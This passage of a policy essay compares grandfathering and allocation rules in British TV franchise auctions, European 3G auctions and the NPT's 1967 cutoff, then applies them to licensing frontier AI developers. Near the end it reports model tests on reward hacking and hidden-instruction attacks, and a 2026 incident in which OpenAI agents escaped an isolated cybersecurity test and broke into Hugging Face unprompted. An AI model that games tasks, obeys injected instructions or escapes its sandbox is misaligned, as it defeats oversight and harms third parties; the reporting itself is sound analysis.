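| Northwest | Granada, £9m | North West, £35.30m | Granada |
| Northern Ireland | Ulster, £1.03m | TVNi, £3.10m | Ulster |
| North of Scotland | Grampian, £720,000 | North of Scotland TV, £2.71m | Grampian |
| Channel Islands | Channel, £1,000 | CI3, £102,000 | Channel |
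| Yorkshire | Yorkshire, £37.70m | Viking, £30.12m | Yorkshire |
| Wales and west | HTV, £20.53m | Merlin, £19.37m | HTV |
| East of England | Anglia, £17.80m | Three East, £14.08m | Anglia |
| Northeast | Tyne Tees, £15.06m | North East, £5.01m | Tyne Tees |
| Midlands | Central, £2,000 | None | Central |
| Central Scotland | Scottish, £2,000 | None | Scottish |
| Borders | Border, £52,000 | None | Border |

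Twelve incumbents kept their licenses and four lost them. Thames and TV-am passed the quality test but were outbid. TVS and TSW, which were newcomers in 1980, bid the most but lost because the ITC thought they couldn't afford both the payments and the programs they had promised. When a member of Parliament asked how TSW could have passed the quality threshold, bid the most and lost, the Home Secretary called it a riddle, according to the UK Parliament's *Television franchises*. He defended the result for bringing "new blood" into television.

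The thresholds helped incumbents more than they hurt them. The Media Leader reports that the ITC never used the exception for outstanding quality, so every higher bidder that lost must have failed one of the tests. Five incumbents kept their licenses this way, including Granada, whose challenger had bid almost four times as much. If the highest bid had always won, seven incumbents would have lost instead of four, although companies would surely have bid differently under that rule. The ITC also had some room for judgment. It first considered the business plans of Yorkshire, HTV and Tyne Tees marginal, then passed all three.

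The auction also shows why a seller needs a minimum price. Central kept one of the largest regions in the country for £2,000 a year because nobody bid against it, while Carlton agreed to pay more than 20,000 times as much. Tyne Tees, by contrast, bid three times as much as its only rival, so it promised about £10 million a year more than it needed to.

The order of the tests is worth copying for AI, because a large payment can't influence officials who judge safety before they open the bids. They would also need a test like the one TVS failed, of whether a bidder can afford its bid, since a developer that has promised too much money may try to recover it by spending less on safety.

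### Five licenses in Britain and the Netherlands

In 2000 European governments began to auction licenses for third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which would bring the internet to phones. Incumbents already had customers and radio masts, so a newcomer would have to spend more than they did and would earn less.

van Damme (2002), in *The Dutch UMTS-Auction*, estimates how large this gap was in the Netherlands. Each subscriber would bring in about €3,000 over time, at that day's value. An incumbent with a third of six million subscribers could therefore expect revenue of €6 billion, and after €1 billion for the network, the license would be worth €5 billion. A newcomer might win only a tenth of the subscribers, which would bring in €1.8 billion, and it would pay a third more for its network. Its license would be worth about €0.5 billion. No newcomer with those prospects could outbid an incumbent,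 even before the incumbent considered the value of keeping a competitor out.

Britain's advisers worried from the start that newcomers would not bid against the incumbents. Binmore and Klemperer (2002) describe the auction their team helped design in *The Biggest Auction Ever*. Britain had four mobile companies, and at first the government expected to sell only four licenses. The advisers planned an auction in which the price would rise until five bidders were left, who would then each make a final sealed bid. An incumbent can always answer an open bid with a higher one, but it can't be sure of beating a sealed bid, so newcomers would have some reason to enter.

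Then engineers found room for a fifth license. The government reserved the largest license, A, for a newcomer and limited each bidder to one. It could now use a simpler auction with open bidding, because at least one newcomer was certain to win. Two incumbents also agreed to let newcomers' customers use their networks, which made it easier for a newcomer to start a service before finishing its own network.

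The Netherlands had five incumbents and sold five licenses through open bidding, with none reserved for newcomers. The government had first proposed four. KPN, the largest incumbent, had followed the British discussions and understood that newcomers would do badly if there were as many licenses as incumbents, so it lobbied for five. Van Damme found in the minutes of the industry's consultation group that the incumbents had kept newcomers out of the meetings, once by saying the room was too crowded.

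| | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | 4 | 5 |
| Licenses | 5, one reserved | 5, none reserved |
| Companies that bid | 13 | 6 |
| Newcomers that bid | 9 | 1 |
| Newcomers that won | 1 | 0 |
| Revenue | About €39 billion | Less than €3 billion |
| Revenue per person | €650 | €170 |

The Dutch government had forecast that its auction of mobile licenses would raise almost €10 billion. Ten companies registered, but Deutsche Telekom's mobile company then partnered with one incumbent, and Hutchison, a Hong Kong group, partnered with another. Two more companies withdrew, one of them 20 minutes before the start. That left the incumbents facing only Versatel, a small company that admitted it did not expect to win. Versatel said publicly that it didn't want the incumbents to get their licenses for nothing, and invited them to offer it access to their networks. *How (Not) to Run Auctions*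 (Klemperer, 2002) recounts that Versatel stopped bidding after Telfort, an incumbent, threatened to sue it for damages.

Binmore and Klemperer have an obvious interest in praising the British design, and van Damme judges the Dutch one less harshly than they do. The Dutch government had not made revenue or new entry an official goal. Three of the five Dutch incumbents had entered the market only in 1998 and had less than 8 percent of subscribers each, so the Netherlands already had some of the competition that Britain was trying to create. Britain also benefited from holding its auction first, when investors were most excited about 3G and nobody knew which newcomers were strongest.

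The British reservation gave the winning newcomer a discount. TIW, which Hutchison largely owned, paid about £4.4 billion for license A, while Vodafone paid about £6 billion for a slightly smaller license. But competition from newcomers made the other winners pay more. The minimum prices for all five licenses totaled about £500 million, and without newcomers, the four incumbents might have paid little more than that. Britain had awarded its previous mobile licenses on merit, and each winner originally paid around £40,000.

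### What helped newcomers, and what happened to service

An extra license was more useful to newcomers than a well-run auction. Switzerland had three incumbents and offered four licenses, with a limit of one each, so a newcomer had to get one even though the auction went badly. The number of potential bidders fell from nine to four in the final week, partly because the government let them form joint bids, and the winners paid only about €20 per person.

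Newcomers sometimes succeeded without an extra license. In 2001 Denmark, much like the Netherlands, sold as many licenses as it had incumbents (four), but it used sealed bids. Hutchison's Danish company won one, leaving the incumbent Sonofon without a license. This result fits Klemperer's argument for sealed bids, but it is only one case, and companies had revised their hopes for 3G by then. Britain's television auction also used sealed bids, so Thames and TV-am had to bid without knowing their challengers' offers.

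Winning a license did not make a newcomer a lasting competitor. MobilCom and Quam in Germany and Ipse 2000 in Italy won 3G licenses but never opened 3G networks. Hutchison's British company, Three, opened in 2003 and lasted much longer. In 2016 the European Commission blocked its purchase of a larger rival, O2, because it expected the merger to leave customers with less choice and higher prices. Three challenged that decision in court for years and then merged with Vodafone's British business in 2025.

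Mobile companies often said that expensive licenses would raise prices and slow investment. Binmore and Klemperer answer that a company charges whatever earns it the most, and money it has already spent doesn't change that price. If the government refunded the license fees ten years later, the companies would keep the refund and charge the same prices. High fees could still delay investment if a company had trouble borrowing, but by the summer of 2001 at least four of the five British winners had arranged the money for their networks. The licenses required each winner to cover 80 percent of the population by the end of 2007. Only O2 missed the target, covering about 76 percent.

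The effect on British television is less clear. The new companies kept the service going, and the ITC estimated that program makers would have about as much money as before. But some licensees struggled with their payments, which the ITC later reduced for several companies, including GMTV (formerly Sunrise). Companies began to merge once the law allowed it, and by 2004 Carlton and Granada had formed ITV plc, which held most of the licenses. Satellite channels were taking viewers during the same years, so it is hard to say how much the auction contributed to these changes.

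Britain held each contest only once. The television licenses ran for ten years, but the law allowed the ITC to renew them without another auction, and no government has held one since. The 3G licenses were due to end in 2021, but the government removed their end date and arranged for the holders to pay annual fees. This gave the mobile companies tenure much like an American broadcaster's, except that they pay the public for it.

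## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its 1967 cutoff date

The best-known case of grandfathering between states is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It opened for signature in 1968 and divided states into two classes by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Like Britain's 3G licenses, it initially had a limited term, in its case 25 years. In 1995 its members could have renewed it for another limited period, but they made it permanent.

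### Who counts as a nuclear-weapon state

Article IX(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before January 1, 1967. Five states qualify: the United States (which first tested in 1945), the Soviet Union (1949), the United Kingdom (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). Every other member is classed as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

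Non-nuclear states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states get them, but the treaty doesn't require these five to accept inspections.

The five nuclear-weapon states hold something close to a license, but no authority granted it and none can revoke it. They may keep their weapons under the treaty only because its ban applies to everyone else. For a newcomer, though, the effect is the same as a regime capped at five licenses that are all taken.

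To qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, a country had to have exploded a device as well as built one. Israel secretly became able to build a bomb in about 1967, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, but it had not openly tested one. South Africa later built six devices, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear state. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia inherited its status as a nuclear-weapon state. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also had Soviet weapons on their territory but agreed to join as non-nuclear states. The closed list probably simplified the negotiations, since the treaty had no procedure for Ukraine to apply to become a sixth nuclear-weapon state.

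### Why negotiators chose a past date

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the committee in Geneva that negotiated the treaty. Timerbaev (1999), a former Soviet diplomat, reports in his history *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that the two countries proposed the definition in their draft of August 24, 1967, and that it never changed. The cutoff date had therefore passed almost eight months before the draft appeared, and 18 months before any state could sign the treaty.

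Timerbaev appears to connect the definition with a concern that a state could build a weapon after the treaty took effect and so become a nuclear-weapon state. Whatever the negotiators said to each other, the treaty needed a cutoff date to prevent this. If the definition covered any state that had exploded a device, a non-nuclear member could exempt itself from the ban by exploding one.

A future cutoff date would have solved that problem but given countries a reason to arm before the deadline. Suppose a country sees a one in five chance that it will someday need nuclear weapons. Having them would then be worth 100 to it, and building them costs 15. If it can decide later, it does best to wait and build only if the need arises, so its expected gain is one fifth of 85, or 17. If it must instead test within two years or give up the right forever, building at once brings an expected gain of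 20 minus 15, or 5, while doing nothing brings zero. The deadline raises the chance that the country will arm from 20 percent to near certainty. Its neighbors can make the same calculation, and each one that arms gives the others more reason to do so.

Some countries might have been able to win such a race. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) recounts that in 1960 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru asked Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear program, how long it would take to build a bomb, and Bhabha said about a year. He was probably too optimistic, since India's first nuclear explosion came only in 1974. But if the cutoff had been the day the treaty took effect in March 1970, the August 1967 draft would have given governments 30 months' notice.

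Governments can't rush to meet a cutoff date that has already passed when it is announced, but they can hurry if they expect one. The United States presented its first draft treaty in August 1965, 16 months before the eventual cutoff. Kumar, who has written on India's rejection of the treaty, asks why India didn't test before 1967, and whether its leaders misjudged the treaty or hoped for a more balanced one.

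The people who write the rule can also choose a past date that suits them. A cutoff of January 1, 1964, would have excluded China, and January 1, 1960, would have excluded France as well. The NPT's date is easier to defend than Oklahoma's in *Guinn* because it included every state known to have tested a weapon, even China, which was then hostile to both governments that proposed the date.

No country tested its first nuclear weapon between October 1964, when China did, and May 1974, when India did. Any cutoff date in those nine and a half years would have produced the same five nuclear-weapon states, provided that governments did not know the date in advance.

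### What the other states received

The excluded states wanted something in return. Weiss describes two bargains, one about disarmament and one about peaceful technology.

The promise to disarm came late and was weak. According to Timerbaev, the American and Soviet drafts of 1965 and the joint draft of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in their preambles. In September 1967 Mexico proposed an article that would oblige the nuclear states to negotiate specific measures, including the destruction of their stockpiles. The two superpowers accepted the article but removed the list of measures. Sweden then got them to promise negotiations "at an early date" and to name nuclear disarmament explicitly. Romania wanted concrete steps within five years, but the Soviet Union refused.

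Article VI of the treaty commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The CSSS JMCNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2019) points out that this obliges the nuclear states to negotiate, but not to reach an agreement or carry one out. The International Court of Justice took a stricter view in a 1996 advisory opinion, holding that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, though it set no deadline.

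Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. Weiss considers this article critical to winning the excluded states' support. It was also risky, because the plants that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb. West Germany wanted to be sure it could have a civilian program just short of a weapon, and Article IV protected that option for every member.

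Non-aligned states also asked for a binding promise that nuclear states would not attack them with nuclear weapons and would help them if anyone else did. The treaty did not include one. The UN Security Council passed a resolution on the subject in June 1968, but it offered less than they had asked for.

The incumbents received their advantage as soon as the treaty took effect, while much of what they offered in return was a promise about the future. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so each of the five can veto any change to the terms, even one that would remove its status.

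### What non-nuclear states gave up in 1995

The superpowers wanted the treaty to last forever. According to Timerbaev, Italy, apparently working with West Germany, proposed in 1967 that it run for a fixed number of years and then continue only for members that chose to stay. Switzerland argued that nobody should make a permanent commitment in a field where science was changing so unpredictably. The compromise was a conference after 25 years, at which a majority would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

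CSSS JMCNS explains that this would have let members end the treaty by extending it only for a short final term. They could also have chosen a series of renewable periods. Periods of 25 years would have put the next decision in 2020, while five-year periods would have given members six more chances to bargain by 2025.

At the conference in May 1995, many developing countries were disappointed with progress on disarmament. According to the Arms Control Association, they feared that an indefinite extension would let the nuclear states keep their weapons forever. They still accepted it without a vote, as part of a package that gave them stronger reviews of the treaty every five years and disarmament goals, including a ban on all nuclear tests and talks on ending the production of material for weapons. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

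Most of the package has not been delivered. The test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. The Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. In 2000 the nuclear states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, again without a date. The world does have far fewer warheads than it did. Timerbaev cites estimates of 60,000 to 80,000 for the two superpowers at the peak of the Cold War, and all nine nuclear-armed states now have about 12,000. But the largest cuts followed the end of the Cold War, and it is hard to credit Article VI with many of them.

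In 1995, the non-nuclear states gave up the power to make the treaty's survival depend on what the nuclear states did. They can still refuse to approve a final document at review conferences, reject new inspection rules or leave the treaty individually. Many have also tried to change the law without the nuclear states. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

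However, the power the non-nuclear states gave up was weaker than it looks. When a broadcaster's license expires, the broadcaster has to stop broadcasting. If the NPT had expired, the five nuclear-weapon states would have kept their weapons and every other state would have been free to build some. Egypt or Indonesia could threaten to let the treaty lapse, but a lapse would also have released their neighbors from the ban. An AI treaty that copied this design would have the same fault. An end date puts pressure on incumbents only if it ends their privilege and leaves the other rules in force.

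### Nine armed states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that by the 1970s a president might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Today nine countries have them. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) counts only five countries that developed them after the treaty was signed: Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which has since given them up.

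Kennedy was warning about a possibility, so the gap between 25 and nine doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. A better comparison uses the countries that observers in the mid-1960s thought were technically able to build a bomb within ten years. CSSS JMCNS lists eleven: Australia, Canada, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, India, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan. Of these, only India and Israel built one. Three countries not on the list, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, also built weapons, so technical ability was evidently a poor guide to which countries would go ahead.

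Researchers disagree about how much of this restraint the treaty explains. The National Security Archive quotes two Norwegian analysts, M. Maerli and S. Lodgaard, who think there would have been many more nuclear states without it. Etel Solingen credits the treaty with some successes but thinks leaders' concern for their political survival at home may have mattered more.

Alliances are another explanation. Seven of the eleven (Australia, Canada, West Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) had American protection, and the United States used its influence to stop a secret program in Taiwan. Sweden and Switzerland are better evidence that the treaty had an effect, because both were neutral and joined it. However, cost and domestic opposition also counted against a Swedish bomb.

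The membership record doesn't show whether the treaty restrained its members. India, Israel and Pakistan refused to join and all have nuclear weapons, while nearly every member has gone without them. The same pattern would appear if the treaty restrained its members or if it had no effect and only countries that didn't want a bomb signed. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since Australia had serious doubts about giving up the option of building a bomb but later joined anyway.

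Even if the treaty was the main reason proliferation stayed limited, the special status of the five may not have been what made it succeed. Defenders of that status usually argue that the nuclear powers would never have accepted a treaty that required them to disarm. That is surely true of the United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote the drafts. But France and China received the same status and still stayed out until 1992. China called the treaty discriminatory even though it favored China, and France said it would behave as if it had signed. Recognition alone therefore didn't persuade them to join, and the treaty functioned for 22 years without them.

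The excluded states' consent mattered more. A small group of incumbents can grant itself a privilege, but it still has to persuade the countries it leaves out. The Soviet Union saw little point in a treaty without West Germany, which held out until 1969.

### India's objection and the two-tier system

India complained about inequality long before the cutoff existed. At a conference on the IAEA's founding statute in 1956, Bhabha warned of a world divided into atomic "haves" and "have-nots". When the NPT negotiations began, India's delegate compared the nuclear powers to an emperor who banned drinking while drunk himself. Weiss thinks India's opposition probably became fixed once it was clear that the date would exclude India but include China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962.

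India also had a practical reason to refuse. *NPT@50*, from the Indian defense institute IDSA, concludes from official documents that the government refused out of national interest, including a wish to keep its nuclear option open, but presented the decision as a matter of principle. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi saw no alternative with China "at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines", according to an American record. A fairer rule might therefore not have satisfied India unless it had also disarmed China.

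In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful, and exporting countries tightened their controls on nuclear trade in response. India tested weapons openly in 1998, and Pakistan did the same within weeks. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* notes that India, Israel and Pakistan could still join the treaty only as non-nuclear states, so they would have to disarm first.

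According to Weiss, India went without nuclear trade for decades because it stayed outside the treaty, and this slowed its power program and other high-technology industries. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear exports, allowed its members to trade with India after India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspection. India kept its weapons and still obtained much of what Article IV offers to countries that give them up.

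This history gives some support to the theory of entrenchment. The five recognized nuclear states have kept their legal status for nearly six decades without having to show that they look after their weapons better than India does. Yet the status has become less valuable, because India now has both nuclear weapons and nuclear trade without it. A strict cutoff that governments later relax for an important country can be worse than a rule that stays strict or one that is flexible from the start, because it angers the excluded country, in India's case for 34 years, and then annoys the members that obeyed.

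North Korea exposed another weakness in the treaty, which is that a country could legally acquire most of what it needed for a bomb as a member and then leave. A State Department analyst had foreseen this in 1968, before the treaty was signed. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 1993, and suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice, and in 2006 it tested a weapon. Other governments still dispute whether the withdrawal was legal.

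The review conferences are harder to learn from. Those of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed, but they work by consensus, so a few states can block agreement for reasons that have little to do with the 1967 date. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada objected to plans for a conference on the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Members also disagreed in 2015 about the pace of disarmament, which is closer to the original grievance. The repeated failures suggest that the bargain is under strain, but not that members are about to abandon it, and only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving.

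### Licensing states by date or by standard

An agreement on AI might also allow only some countries to develop frontier systems. Negotiators could choose those countries by a date, as in the NPT, or by a standard that any country may meet.

| Rule for admitting states | How a newcomer gets in | What governments will do before the rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Past date | It can't | Argue over the date |
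| Future date | By reaching the frontier in time | Race to qualify |
| Standard | By meeting it, at any time | Argue over the standard |

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organization that would certify jurisdictions, not individual companies. A country would qualify by adopting and enforcing rules that meet international standards. Members could refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries the chips needed for AI.

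In a 2025 paper, Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which he describes as an NPT for AI. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. This is closer to Article III of the NPT than to the 1967 cutoff. Under Article III, members may supply a non-nuclear state with uranium or specialized equipment only if inspectors can check how it is used. Belfield's agreement would apply to frontier AI the kind of standard the NPT used for reactors, rather than a cutoff date like the one it used for weapons.

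A standard would address much of India's complaint. In 1968 India could do nothing to become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, but under either AI proposal a country that missed the first round could pass the necessary laws and apply again. The authority could also withdraw certification from a country that stopped enforcing its rules, whereas the NPT does not allow the five nuclear-weapon states to be stripped of their status.

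The main argument for a cutoff date is that it limits the number of license holders. If nuclear weapons had been open to any state that could guard them safely, Sweden and Switzerland might well have qualified, and the world could now have many more nuclear powers. Even responsible owners add to the chance of war or accident. Whether frontier AI is similar depends on the danger. If the worry is careless development, ten careful countries may be safer than five chosen because they developed the technology early. The case for a small closed group is stronger if competition makes every developer less careful, because each new entrant then adds risk however good its laws are.

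A cutoff date is also much easier to check than the quality of a country's regulation. Governments could see that China had exploded a bomb before 1967, but they would argue for years about whether another country's AI regulator was independent. Inspectors might approve an ally with weak enforcement and reject a rival with better rules.

A standard would not remove every advantage of being early, either. Refusing to sell chips has little effect on a country that makes its own, and the countries that control chip production would decide whether anyone else could use a certificate. Those countries could demand favorable terms before joining, much as the two superpowers did in 1967.

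### Where the comparison fails

The NPT's definition works because a nuclear explosion happens at a definite time and a country either has caused one or has not. AI has no equivalent event, so a government would have to define the frontier by computing power, test scores or some other measure, and the frontier would have moved by the time it settled on a definition. A bomb from 1945 can still destroy a city, so the ability to build one still matters. A language model that led the world in 2022 would now be far behind, so having built one shows little about whether a country belongs among the leaders.

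The other difference is that governments build nuclear weapons, while companies build most frontier AI. A license for a country would not decide which of its companies may train models. The United States could hold a grandfathered license under a treaty and still award licenses to its own companies through open competition. Companies can also have ties to more than one country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner, so both Britain and the United States could claim its work.

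Excluded countries would probably give up more than they did under the NPT. A country can have nuclear power without nuclear weapons, but the same AI model can write software, design drugs and help plan a cyberattack. The equivalent of Article IV would be a promise to give excluded countries access to the licensed countries' models. They would have good reason to doubt that promise after the American export restrictions of June 2026, which caused customers everywhere to lose access to two Anthropic models. An excluded country might want an enforceable right of access, or copies of the models to run on its own computers, but providing copies would make theft and misuse harder to prevent.

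### A cutoff of January 1, 2023

Developers have known since Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 that being early might one day bring a legal advantage. A cutoff that nobody could have raced to meet would need to fall before then. January 1, 2023, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, is a natural choice. The table applies this date to nine of today's developers.

| Developer | Founded | First major language model released | Released before 2023? |
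|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google 1998, DeepMind 2010 | T5, 2019 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | GPT-2, 2019 | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | OPT, May 2022 | Yes |
| Zhipu (China) | 2019 | GLM-130B, August 2022 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | No |
| Mistral (France) | 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | No |
| Moonshot (China) | 2023 | Kimi, October 2023 | No |
| xAI | 2023 | Grok, November 2023 | No |
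| DeepSeek (China) | 2023 | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 | No |

Four of the nine would qualify. The other five would not, including xAI, which has since reached the frontier. The founders of the excluded companies could not have competed independently, but they might have joined or bought a licensed company, so the world would not necessarily have lost all of their work.

Whether a cutoff rule would exclude Anthropic depends on its wording. A rule that required a company to have trained a model would include Anthropic, which had finished training an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022. A rule that required a release would exclude it because it held Claude back, partly for more safety testing. The NPT draws the same distinction by requiring that a state have "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device. If governments had announced a release rule in the summer of 2022, with the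 deadline still ahead, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to release Claude immediately.

The definition of a frontier model would matter even more. Google qualifies in the table because of T5, a fairly small model. Google announced a much larger one, PaLM, in April 2022 but did not offer it to outside developers until 2023, so a rule that counted only releases of leading models might exclude the company that invented the transformer. A rule based on computing power could be even stricter. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Outside estimates put PaLM at about a quarter of that threshold and GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, at about twice the threshold. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have been the only company to receive a license.

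The results for countries are just as sensitive. If a country qualified by having trained a language model with at least 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) before 2023, the United States and China would pass easily. South Korea, Israel and Russia would also pass, through models from Naver, AI21 and Yandex. The United Arab Emirates would fail, because its Falcon model did not reach that size until September 2023. France's result would depend on whether BLOOM counted as French, since researchers from many countries trained it on a French public supercomputer in 2022. The rule would give Russia a permanent place for a model that was never close to the best, and would exclude the United Arab Emirates, which has since invested heavily in AI.

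Moving the date by one year completely changes the answer for the nine companies in the table, all of which had released a model by January 1, 2024, whereas the nuclear list would have been the same for any date in a period of nine and a half years. Legislators who want a cutoff for AI therefore face a choice that the NPT's negotiators did not. An early date rewards nobody for racing, but it leaves out much of the present frontier. A date in late 2026 would include today's leaders, but they have had more than three years to prepare for it.

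## Whether incumbents are the safer choice

A rule that licensed only companies that had released a major language model before January 1, 2023, would exclude Anthropic, which has the best safety grade in the Future of Life Institute's latest ranking of AI developers. It would also exclude the three companies with the worst grades, so an early first release is at best a rough guide to a company's safety. People who defend grandfathering on safety grounds may think that incumbents have more safety expertise, that officials can supervise them more easily, or that licensing them reduces racing, in which developers neglect safety for fear that a competitor will get ahead.

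### A cap already limits the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a contest in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. In their model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely. This is a reason to limit the number of developers, but it doesn't favor incumbents. If a government issues five licenses, there will be five licensed developers whether it grandfathers incumbents, holds an auction or draws lots.

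Grandfathering could still reduce racing if refused incumbents ignored the law. An incumbent that loses an open competition still has its chips, staff and trained models, and might continue in secret or move abroad, leaving six companies racing instead of five. A refused newcomer has fewer of these resources. But this is mainly an enforcement problem, and a cap on licenses doesn't really limit the number of developers if the government can't stop unlicensed ones.

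Grandfathering would license the companies that are already racing. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the industry's voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. A licensing law could require every license holder to pause under the same conditions, whether it grandfathered incumbents or chose holders through open competition.

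The allocation rule affects what companies do before they get a license. Suppose companies D and E compete for the last license, which is worth 100 to either. Each can spend 10 on three months of safety tests before it applies. If both test or neither does, each has an even chance of winning.

Now suppose officials choose the more capable applicant. If only one company tests, the other uses the three months to pull ahead and wins nine times in ten. E should skip the tests whatever D does. If D tests, E can expect 90 by skipping and 40 by testing. If D skips, E can expect 50 by skipping and nothing by testing. D reasons the same way, so neither company tests.

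If officials judge safety evidence instead, and a company that tests beats one that doesn't nine times in ten, the incentives reverse and both companies test. If D skips testing, E can expect 80 by testing and 50 by skipping. If D tests, E can expect 40 by testing and 10 by skipping.

Safety evidence is hard to judge because a company could submit polished reports of easy tests, or avoid looking for problems that it would have to report. Grandfathering with a past cutoff date is better than a contest on capability because it avoids a race to qualify. But an incumbent that is certain of its license doesn't need to produce safety evidence to get it.

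### Grades for expertise

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence until June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards, though not every expert graded every area. Experts could decide how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades. The founding years in the table are not from the index.

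| Developer | Founded | Score | Grade | Answered the institute's survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 2019 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | F | No |
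| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F | No |

The three companies founded in 2023 have the three lowest scores, averaging 0.48, while the six older companies average 1.67. This somewhat supports the claim that incumbents have more expertise, because a developer needs time to hire safety researchers and build a testing program.

The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Answering it is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers supply evidence for others, such as how a company protects whistleblowers. xAI had answered in every earlier edition but didn't this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The fall may partly reflect missing information, although the experts also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

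The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report, and that it has too little information to judge how well they protect their model weights from theft, which would matter a lot to a licensing authority. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organized against developing superintelligence, so the grades partly reward agreement with the institute's views. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

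A larger problem for the comparison is that the index includes no true newcomers. It covers companies that have, or once had, one of the most capable models, with some allowance for region. xAI, which received an F, had already reached the frontier and would probably be an incumbent under a law passed today. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and their company overtook OpenAI on these grades within five years, which shows that expertise can move to a new company. A company founded this year by experienced safety researchers might do well too, but the index wouldn't include it until it had built a frontier model.

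No company scored above a D+ for its plans to control systems that match or exceed human abilities. If officials required a B for a license, none of the nine would qualify on its overall grade.

Tests of the models themselves give a less orderly picture. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results from Gray Swan, an AI testing company. One measure is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 percent of the time across 25 scenarios, and two Anthropic models did it 4.1 percent of the time. The rate was 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. Models from Z.ai and Moonshot, a Chinese company founded in 2023, were also among the worst.

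However, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on a test of whether hidden instructions could take control of a model. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3 percent for a model from Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have an advantage in training models not to cheat, but incumbents had both the best and the worst results for reward hacking. An authority that wanted this expertise would do better to test for it than to assume every incumbent has it.

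### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. About 700 agents took part, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. They were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation but got around the restrictions. No person had told them to attack the platform. OpenAI later acknowledged that warning signs in earlier weeks could have led it to respond sooner.

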